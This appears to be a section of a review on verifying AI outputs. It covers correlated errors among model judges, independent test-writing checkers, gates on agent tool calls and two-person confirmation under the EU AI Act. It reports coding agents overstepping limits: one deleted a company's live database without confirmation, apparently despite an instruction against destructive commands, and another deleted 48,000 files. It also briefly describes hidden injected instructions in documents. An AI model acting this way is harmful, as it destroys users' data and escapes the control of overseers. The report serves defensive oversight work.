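Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict corrects random errors but not consistent ones. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria. On those criteria, its single verdicts were correct 10.5% of the time, and the majority of nine verdicts was never correct.

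Even an imperfect judge could be useful if it reads evidence that the agents ignored. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. These figures come from an AI model's annotations, but they suggest that a separate judge would often have had evidence to find.

### Why models from different companies share mistakes

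AI companies train their models on overlapping collections of text and use similar methods to adjust the models' behaviour. Some also train one model on another's outputs, which is called *distillation*. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that all three may lead models to make the same errors, but it does not establish the cause. For instance, if thousands of web pages repeat the same false claim, one model may state it and another may accept it as true.

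*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often language models make the same mistakes, covering more than 350 models. Some of the data came from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard on which 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

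Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers would tempt any model. Kuai and colleagues used a stricter one in their study of 18 models. For each pair, they used the other 16 models to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Some pairs, including pairs of leading models from different companies, still failed together and chose the same wrong option significantly more often than these estimates predicted.

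Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both the producer and the judge may therefore make their remaining errors more alike. The number of shared errors could still fall, because better models make fewer errors.

A judge model overrates other models when they make the same mistakes it does. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the key for grading other models. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Kuai and colleagues had three models grade written answers and found that a judge's approval tended to be less reliable for models that shared more of its errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

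They then gave less weight to judges that shared errors with each other or with the producer, which raised the accuracy of a three-judge panel from 84.7% to 88.2%. The simpler method of weighting judges by their individual accuracy achieved almost all of this gain, reaching 88.1%.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Some developers use a panel of judges and take a majority vote, hoping that different models will correct each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it.

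The judges were each wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on about 0.04 cases in 1,000, the product of their error rates. In fact, all nine were wrong on 51. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always fail on the same items.

Kohli converted this correlation into a number of *effective votes*, using a formula from survey statistics. Suppose that each judge's error has variance σ² and that every pair of judges has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of *k* errors contains σ² once for each judge and ρσ² once for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of their average:

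Var(average of k judges) = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The panel is therefore worth as much as *n* independent judges when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges with the same correlation would provide 1.95, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

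The panel's accuracy was correspondingly disappointing. Kohli repeated the test on two similar tasks and on a fourth task in which judges chose the better of two AI responses.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
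| Choosing the better AI response | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

(A user would need some correct answers to find out which judge was the best.)

Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the pairs in the first set, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%.

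Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The average correlation was 0.047 higher for two models from the same company than for two from different ones, and the highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Part of the correlation may come from the choice of material. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and where the annotators were almost evenly split, a judge that sided with the minority was not clearly wrong. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The judges are also old models, though Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that more accurate ones would be more independent.

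### Less overlap among three newer judges

Peng and colleagues found more encouraging results when they compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. They concluded that failures depended more on which model was judging than on how difficult the criterion was.

These percentages look much lower than Kohli's 0.391 or Kim and colleagues' 60%, but the three studies measured different things.

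| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer (Kim and colleagues) | How often two models agree when both are wrong | 60% and 42% |
| Error correlation (Kohli) | How strongly one judge's being wrong goes with another's, given how often each is wrong | 0.391 |
| Error overlap (Peng and colleagues) | How much of the judges' errors they have in common | 16.1% and 20.6% |

Kim and colleagues' measure cannot apply to yes-or-no verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong on a question always give the same verdict. Overlap also depends heavily on how often the judges are wrong. Peng and colleagues don't give a formula for overlap, but the usual one divides the number of errors that two judges share by the total number of errors that either makes.

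If two judges are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and share 28 of those errors, at least one of them is wrong on 172 cases. The overlap is 28 of 172, or about 16%. Independent judges would share about 10 errors. The correlation between the two judges' errors is 0.2, and it would be about 0.27 if the overlap were 20.6%. On this reading, the newer judges are more independent than Kohli's panel, but they still share nearly three times as many errors as chance would produce.

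The choice of material probably explains some of the remaining difference, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, while Kohli sought out pairs on which people disagree.

Judges' errors can also overlap little because the judges err in opposite directions. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while the other two were permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict judge's errors are mostly good outputs it blocks, and a permissive judge's are mostly bad outputs it passes, so few of their errors can coincide. Even when the overall overlap is low, two permissive judges might pass many of the same bad outputs.

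These measures compare models that do the same task, rather than a checker with the producer it checks, so none of them is the false acceptance rate.

### A fresh context or a different model

Coding agents often write a program, write the tests for it and then report that the tests pass. Sion and April (2026) asked in *Who Verifies the Builder?* whether a separate checker would write better tests, and whether it should be a different model from the one that wrote the program.

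One adaptation of IEEE 1012 applies the standard's three kinds of independence to AI agents. Technical independence means the checker does not see the builder's conversation or reasoning, and may also mean using a different model. Managerial independence means the builder's own software cannot start, configure or stop the checker. The adaptation replaces financial independence with a requirement that the checker's objective not depend on the builder's success.

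The experiment tested only technical independence. Sion and April registered its two hypotheses, the models and the procedures before running it. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small services, each from a specification of ten requirements. One service handled documents and payments, another handled room bookings, and the third handled equipment loans. The builder also wrote its own tests.

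A checker then wrote tests in a new conversation. It first saw only the specification, so that the program could not influence its reading of the requirements. Next it read the program and added more tests, leaving the first ones unchanged. It also received up to six slightly altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch, and could add tests to catch them. One checker was another copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

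Sion and April compared the tests using 46 *seeded faults*, each a small deliberate error in a correct program. They wrote 14 themselves, and two models not otherwise in the experiment wrote the rest. Sion and April ran everything five times for each service.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments (14 faults) | Room booking (17) | Equipment loans (15) | All 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
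| The same model in a fresh context | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The checker in a fresh context did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. If there were no real difference between them, a result this lopsided would have a probability of 0.006, after correction for testing two hypotheses. The advantage came entirely from two of the services.

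The builder mostly missed faults in subtle behaviour that it had programmed correctly but never tested. For example, a payment service uses a key to recognise a repeated request, so that it does not charge the customer twice. The key should be tied to the user, so that it still works after the user logs out and in again. The builder programmed this correctly, but its tests never detected two seeded faults that tied such a key, or a user's place in a long list, to a single login. The checker in a fresh context detected them in 6 of 10 attempts.

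The improvement could also have come from differences other than fresh context. The checker's only job was testing, and unlike the builder, it could use the altered programs to find gaps. A checker that wrote tests from the specification alone found 90.6% of the faults, so the later steps accounted for part of the gain. A fairer comparison would also give the builder a second round of test-writing in its original conversation.

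### What the different provider's model showed

GPT-5.5 did worse than the fresh copy of Claude on 13 faults, equally well on 33 and better on none. This does not show that using another provider is a bad idea, because Sion and April tested only one model from each provider and could not separate the effect of independence from that of skill at writing tests. GPT-5.5 may have been worse at writing tests. It also used about 70,000 tokens for each service, compared with 126,000 for Claude.

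A more basic limit is that the experiment detected no errors by the builder, whose 15 programs all passed both the tests it could see and a hidden set. The percentages in the table therefore measure how thoroughly each set of tests covered the specification. They do not give a false acceptance rate for the builder's own errors.

Sion and April used each set of tests as a gate that blocked a program if it failed any test. False rejections in the experiment were high.

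| Who wrote the tests | Correct programs blocked, out of 15 | After correcting the test software | Using only tests that a reference program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same model in a fresh context | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Another provider's model | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the blocks in the first column came from a defect in the *harness*, the software that ran the tests. The harness could not run tests written in a common style that supplies a list of inputs, and it recorded each of them as a failure. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that seemed wrong. Sion and April discovered the defect only after the runs, although the builder had reported the cause when it received the failed tests. The defect did not inflate the checkers' detection figures, because those excluded any test that failed on a correct reference program. Both conclusions held when Sion and April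 rescored the results with the affected tests included.

Even with a working harness, the better checker blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. Fewer than 1% of its tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. The last column shows better results than real use would, because a company that already had a correct reference program would not need the builder. In practice, a person would have to review each disputed test, as Sion and April recommend. They also want people to keep the final decision on releasing software.

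The fresh copy of Claude was also better at noticing gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The fresh copy asked about the empty key in all five runs, while the builder and GPT-5.5 never did.

### Adding a second model's review

Sion and April replaced one checker with another. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested what happens when a different model adds a second review. Song distinguishes four dimensions of independence:

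- *Context*: the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
- *Temporal*: the reviewer has no memory of having reviewed the same work before.
- *Structural*: the reviewer is not subordinate to the producer, and so has no reason to defer to it.
- *Model*: the reviewer is a different model.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them in 900 sessions under ten sets of conditions.

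In the main comparison, one review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The mixed pair may therefore have done better than the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because the two models complemented each other.

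Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Of the 150 errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, but only 35 were the same. Together they found 85 and missed 65. If their reviews had been independent, they would have found about 96.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer and a weaker model from another company, was not worth using because it scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session. Different models also raise their own false alarms. Of the 1,995 false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models, at least 136 were claims that a real tool or feature mentioned in the text did not exist, probably because the reviewer's training data did not include it.

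Context mattered less than in Sion and April's experiment. Claude did slightly better in a fresh session than in the conversation where it had written the work, but the difference was not significant. A second review in that same conversation was significantly worse than one in a fresh session. In earlier work, Song attributed this to a rise in false alarms.

Song's data are weaker than Sion and April's. The original outputs of the Claude reviews no longer exist, only summaries written by another AI session. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. A program matched findings to planted errors, partly by comparing them with Korean descriptions of the errors. In the run used for the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while most of the other models' reviews were in Korean. This language difference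 could have understated Claude's results and made the mixed pair look better.

Both studies support using a capable checker that starts from a clean context. Neither establishes that a different provider improves the check by itself.

### Detecting shared errors

When a producer and a judge make the same mistake, they agree, so nobody has a reason to look further. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how much of this error is detectable. They asked 15 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, whether fixed claims were true.

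If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate for independent models, and the second is the effect of correlation. This helps explain why changing providers may achieve little. In one of their comparisons, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Here is what such a change would do for two models that each accept 10% of false claims:

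| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, twice as accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

In this example, doubling the second model's accuracy helps more than changing its family. In the experiments, mixing families gave a benefit of about one percentage point under one method of reading the models' verdicts and no benefit under another.

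Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that models share some errors without knowing any correct answers. They ask each model about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake.

Suppose two models see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, they also both accept the true claim, and the contradiction exposes the error. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both do, their answers are consistent and look the same as two correct answers. The method therefore gives a minimum for the share of jointly accepted claims that are false, which the researchers call the *consistency floor*. In the worst of their data sets, 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted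 were false, and the floor was 11%.

A classifier was trained on the models' internal activity to detect individual shared errors, where the models agree on a wrong answer. Its AUROC is the chance that it ranks a shared error above a correct agreement, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new kinds, and sometimes did worse than guessing. A classifier trained simply to recognise true claims detected shared errors better, scoring 0.90 on familiar data. A more accurate checker was again more useful than a special method for detecting shared errors.

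Only those who hold a model's files can examine its internal activity, but a company without them could still ask its judge model whether a report meets a criterion and, separately, whether it fails to meet it. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the company could send them to a person. This would not catch a judge whose answers are consistent with each other but wrong.

### What would qualify a model judge

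Nobody can prove that a language model is a sound judge of a research report, so the evidence has to be statistical. Kim and colleagues recommend using known correct answers to measure errors for each combination of model and judge. The most important figure for a checker is its false acceptance rate, meaning the share of the producer's real errors that it accepts. Seeded faults are a poor substitute for real errors. In Sion and April's experiment, the seeded faults broke behaviour that the builder had always programmed correctly, so they were not the mistakes it was likely to make.

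A company could take a random sample of the producer's outputs, have qualified people find the wrong ones, and count how many of those the judge accepts. The share of correct outputs in the sample that the judge rejects would give the false rejection rate.

Suppose the judge catches all of 300 wrong outputs. Its false acceptance rate, *p*, is not necessarily zero. The chance of catching all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, and the largest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

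(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate, *p*, is below about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Wrong outputs tested, with none accepted | Upper bound on the false acceptance rate (95% confidence) |
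|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 145 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row is the number of coding cases in Peng and colleagues' collection that failed their criterion. Even a judge with a perfect score on those cases could still pass 2% of bad outputs. One miss in 300 cases would raise the upper bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

Qualifying a checker takes more work when the producer is good, because annotators must review more outputs to find 300 real errors. A producer that is wrong 1% of the time would have to generate about 30,000 outputs. Peng and colleagues' annotators spent about 500 hours on 2,458 cases, or about 12 minutes each. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 outputs would take about 6,100 hours.

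The calculation also assumes that the 300 errors are independent. If they are 30 mistakes that each appear in ten similar outputs, a judge that detects one example of a mistake will probably detect most of the others. The formula for effective votes gives a rough correction. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, ten examples count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent examples. The whole sample then counts as about 55 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1% to 5.5%.

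Future errors must also resemble those in the sample. They may stop doing so if users bring new kinds of task, or if the producer can keep trying until the judge accepts something. If each wrong attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 9.6%. Sion and April limit the builder to three rounds of corrections. They show it the behaviour that failed but not the checker's tests, so the builder cannot simply write a program to pass them.

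The result applies only to the exact judge the company tested, including its prompt, its settings and the number of criteria in each request, so the company needs a fixed version of the model. Peng and colleagues recorded an identifier and an access date for each closed model they used. Song recorded the models requested for the reviews but not the versions the suppliers provided, so nobody could be sure of testing the same reviewers again.

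Kuai and colleagues warn that the errors models share are not permanent, and call for repeated audits as versions change. If only the judge changes, the company can run the new version on the 300 errors it has collected, which might take an hour. If the producer changes, those errors came from a model no longer in use, so people have to find errors made by the new one.

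## Checks on an AI agent's actions before they run

In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task and did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion. Rental companies could not see their bookings or customer records during an outage of more than 30 hours. The cloud provider, Railway, had recovered the data by the following Monday.

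Agents act through *tool calls*, structured requests such as "delete this volume" that software carries out for the model. A *gate* is a checker that examines each call before it runs. The agent is the producer, and commitment happens when the tool acts. PocketOS had no gate that could stop a deletion, and at least one other company later reported a deletion. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

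### What would have stopped the deletion

According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent encountered a mismatch in login credentials in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent one delete request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use. The token was valid, so the API deleted the volume at once. The same request made the volume's backups look unavailable, though Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere.

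According to Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database*, the agent apparently had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Such an instruction is not an independent check, because the agent itself has to apply it.

A narrower token might not have been enough either. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains. In a post quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the company had no warning that the token could also delete volumes. Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but those tokens restrict where a program can act without restricting what it can do there. A token limited to the live project and created to manage its domains might still have allowed the deletion.

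The most reliable check would have been a fixed rule in the API that refused to delete a production volume until a person confirmed, because every delete request reaches the API, whichever program sends it. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident Railway extended this delay to the API. The delay postpones permanent deletion but doesn't add a checker. It would have saved PocketOS's data, because the company would have noticed the loss quickly, but the database would still have been offline until somebody restored it. If the deleted volume were a rarely used archive, the 48 hours could pass before anyone noticed, and the data would be permanently lost.

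### One tool call through Google's gate

Google released a more general gate as a preview in November 2026. A company writes rules in plain language, and a language model checks each tool call the agent proposes against them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). The design comes from the researchers Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

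Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* gives the example of a customer service agent with a rule against automatically processing refunds over $75. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order.

1. The agent sends the customer's message to its model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a proposed call to the refund tool for $89.
2. A component called Agent Gateway intercepts the reply on its way back to the agent. It looks up the rules for that agent and sends them to the policy engine, along with the proposed call and the conversation.
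3. The judge model in the policy engine checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. The customer did ask for a refund, but $89 is over the limit.
4. The engine returns the verdict "DENY" and replaces the proposed call with a message giving the reason. The agent never receives the call, so it cannot run it, but it can explain the refusal to the customer.

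If the order had cost $60, both checks would have passed, and the agent would have received the reply unchanged and called the refund tool.

The check on the user's intent covers actions that the rules don't. In another of Google's examples, a finance agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The gate blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. A check like this might have stopped the PocketOS deletion for the same reason. But the agent there had treated deleting the volume as a step towards finishing its task, and a judge model reading the same conversation might have done the same.

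The gate also needs a rule for what happens when it breaks down. The sample settings in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* make it *fail closed*, so it blocks calls when the policy engine is unavailable. This is safer for deletions and payments, but an outage would then stop every agent that depends on the engine.

### Running the action that the gate approved

An approval covers one action in one set of circumstances, and either can change before the action runs.

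Suppose a gate approves a payment of $500 to account 1234. If the agent's software then rebuilds the payment from its notes, a bug could insert a different account number, and nobody would have checked that payment. To prevent this, the gate can compute a digital fingerprint of the exact call, including the tool, the account and the amount. The payment system then runs a call only if its fingerprint matches an unused approval. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent systems that sign tool calls or payments for similar reasons.

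In Google's design, the approved call goes back to the agent, which then runs the tool. Agent Gateway also sits between the agent and its tools and can apply fixed access rules there. But neither Google's overview nor its set-up guide describes the gateway checking that the call the agent makes is the one the judge approved.

Even when an approval is bound to one exact action, it can become wrong if circumstances change before the action runs. Suppose a gate may approve deleting a volume only if no live service uses it. At 10:00 the gate confirms that the volume is unused, at 10:01 someone connects a live service to it, and at 10:02 the deletion runs. The deletion is exactly the action the gate approved, but it now removes a volume that a live service is using.

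The system can repeat the check when the action runs, or it can tie the approval to a numbered version of the data and refuse to act if the number has changed. Google uses version tags in this way for edits to the policies themselves. An edit can include a tag for the version the editor saw, and the service rejects the edit if the tag no longer matches.

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested both kinds of binding on small live computer networks. AI agents, each restricted to one router, configured the network together. A gate called EvidenceNet then decided whether the job was complete. This check runs after the configuration commands but before later actions that may depend on it, such as an operator moving traffic or removing a backup route.

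Each piece of evidence in EvidenceNet records the router it came from, the command that produced it and the network's version number, which rises with every configuration change. The gate runs once more immediately before the system declares the job complete. Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on 27 sets of evidence that had satisfactory-looking contents but came from the wrong router, had replaced the genuine record or were out of date. The gate rejected all 27, while a checker that looked only at the contents accepted them all. In the nine out-of-date cases, the network had developed a fault after the agents collected the evidence.

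Under the version rule, a change anywhere in the network makes all earlier evidence out of date. On a large network where something changes every few seconds, the gate might never accept a correct job.

### Fixed rules and model judges

One line of code can enforce the refund limit by comparing the amount with 75, and it will give the same answer every time, so no language model is needed. Fixed rules suit any requirement that depends on values in the call or in a database, such as the limits on stock orders. They are much less suitable for deciding whether an email is what the user had in mind. A model judge is useful there, but its verdicts can vary, as a Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec acknowledges. The engineer recommends using the gate alongside other controls.

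Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a second experiment. They took six sets of sound evidence, which they call dossiers, and made four altered copies of each. Every altered copy had one visible defect:

- a snapshot that was out of date;
- output from a command that the task had not specified;
- an observation that a later one contradicted; or
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a router.

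Two language models assessed every dossier three times, without knowing which ones were altered. A small rule-based program assessed them too.

| Checker | Clean dossiers accepted, out of 6 | Altered dossiers rejected, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex Spark | 6 | 0 |

The program's perfect score was almost guaranteed, because Zhang and colleagues had written its rules for these four defects. They also hid the rules from the models, so only the program was set up to look for those defects. A fairer test would have given the models the same rules in plain language, as a company using Google's gate would. The 24 altered dossiers came from only six originals, and both judges were OpenAI models, one of which also powered the study's agents by default. The experiment still shows that a model judge can miss a plainly visible defect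 when nobody has told it to look for it. The program would also have missed any kind of defect its rules didn't cover.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rules should handle known, precisely defined defects. In EvidenceNet, the model can block a job but cannot overrule a failed rule. This division is sensible because a persuasive but mistaken model cannot let through anything the rules forbid. The drawback is that false rejections from both checkers add up.

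### Requirements lost before they reach the gate

A gate can enforce only the requirements it receives. Many companies split a request among several agents. One reads it and briefs the others, and another combines their proposals into a decision. Requirements can be lost in any of these messages. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rate at which policy facts were weakened rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% when a coordinating agent passed the work to others.

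In their own experiment, the first agent had to write down every requirement as an exact quotation from the user's request, together with a condition that a program could test. Ordinary code discarded any quotation that did not appear in the request, signed the list and compared the final decision with it. Under attack, these signed lists reduced unsafe decisions by Qwen3-8B from 69.4% to 9.0%. With gpt-oss-20b, however, the share of runs that ended in a correct decision fell by 28.7 percentage points.

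Chen and colleagues also had a language model check the same decisions, using the same information as the code. The code caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, and the language model caught 59.0%.

The code missed the other 21.3% because the first agent had written down an incorrect list of requirements, which is a failure of specification fidelity. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no unsafe decisions remained. A signature cannot prevent this failure, because it shows only that nobody has altered the list since the first agent made it. When an attacker could influence the first agent before it signed, unsafe decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b.

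A stricter check on the list before signing blocked every decision that this attack had made unsafe. It also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues call this a best case because they based the check's word lists on the attacks it would face. The three main models in the study were all small, so larger ones might extract requirements more accurately.

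### What Google has not published

Google's overview and set-up guide do not give false acceptance or false rejection rates for its gate, or describe a test set. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* that Google plans to test the gate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. The results would help customers judge how well the gate resists hidden instructions, but not how well it applies rules they wrote themselves.

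The gate is only partly independent of the agent. It runs outside the agent, and the company's administrators control its rules, so the agent's developers need not be in charge of it. Its technical independence is weaker because the judge relies on the conversation and the agent's own instructions. For example, if a rule depends on the date of an earnings announcement, Google advises putting the date in those instructions. An error in the date would then affect both the agent and the judge.

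Google also does not name the judge model. The gate works with agents that run on Gemini, Claude, OpenAI's models and others, and a customer whose agent runs on Gemini cannot tell whether the same model is checking the agent's work. Even a different model would probably make some of the same errors.

Without the judge's name and version, a customer also can't know when it has changed. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) compared an older model's decisions on 50 cases with those of the replacement its host recommended. The two models disagreed on 19 cases, and in 18 of those the older model approved and the replacement declined. The models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the gap. If a judge that decides which actions can run changed in this way, it would suddenly block many actions it had previously allowed.

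Customers can collect some evidence themselves by running Google's gate in *dry run* mode, which records verdicts without blocking anything. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls in this mode and 10 of them are wrong. If the judge would have blocked 1% of the correct calls, the log will contain about 100 mistaken denials. Staff can find these by reading only the denials, which gives them a good estimate of the false rejection rate.

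The customer can learn little about false acceptances from the same log, because any wrong calls that the judge missed are among some 9,900 approvals, which somebody would have to read. Even if the judge caught all 10 wrong calls, the customer could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 26% of wrong calls in general. To get a tighter bound, the customer would have to write several hundred wrong calls and run them through the gate in a test environment.

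## Two people confirming a biometric match under the EU AI Act

From December 2027, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will require at least two people to confirm certain face recognition matches before anyone acts on them. The face recognition system is the producer, and the two people are the checkers. Commitment happens when someone acts on the match, for instance by banning a person from a stadium.

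The European Commission's *Article 14* forbids any action or decision based on a biometric system's identification unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The system's supplier must build in measures to ensure this, or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. For example, the software could withhold a name until two people have logged in and confirmed the match.

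### Which identifications the rule covers

The rule applies to remote biometric identification, which Recital 17 of the Act describes as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The rule does not cover one-to-one verification, such as unlocking a phone with a face.

In the European Commission's examples, the rule applies when a stadium uses its cameras after an incident to identify the offenders. It does not apply when the stadium uses face recognition at the entrance to stop banned fans, because visitors actively step in front of the camera. A fan whom the system wrongly turns away therefore has no right under Article 14(5) to a check by two people.

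Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only if EU or national law considers it disproportionate for that use. The Act's other requirements for human oversight would still apply. Waiting for a second reviewer could be dangerous when police are searching for an armed suspect, but a false match can also lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

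*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rule from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already in use by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### What "separately" requires

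The Act does not define "separately". Its explanatory note on the rule (*Recital 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the note, the requirement should not cause unnecessary delay, and it could be enough for the system to log each person's verification automatically.

The Act does not require managerial or financial independence. The two reviewers can have the same manager, and one can even manage the other. The Act also leaves open whether the second reviewer may see the first one's verdict, and whether either may see the system's similarity score. A log can show that two people confirmed a match, but not that the second formed their own opinion.

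Even when the score is hidden, reviewers know that the system has proposed a match, because otherwise they would not have received the pictures.

### How accurately people match faces

Matching strangers' faces is difficult. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that the average person has an error rate of 20% to 30% on standard tests, even in favourable conditions. *Individual differences in the detection, matching and memory of faces* reports average accuracy of 66% to 68%, where guessing would give about 50%.

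Experience doesn't seem to make people much better at matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a second test, they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or trained.

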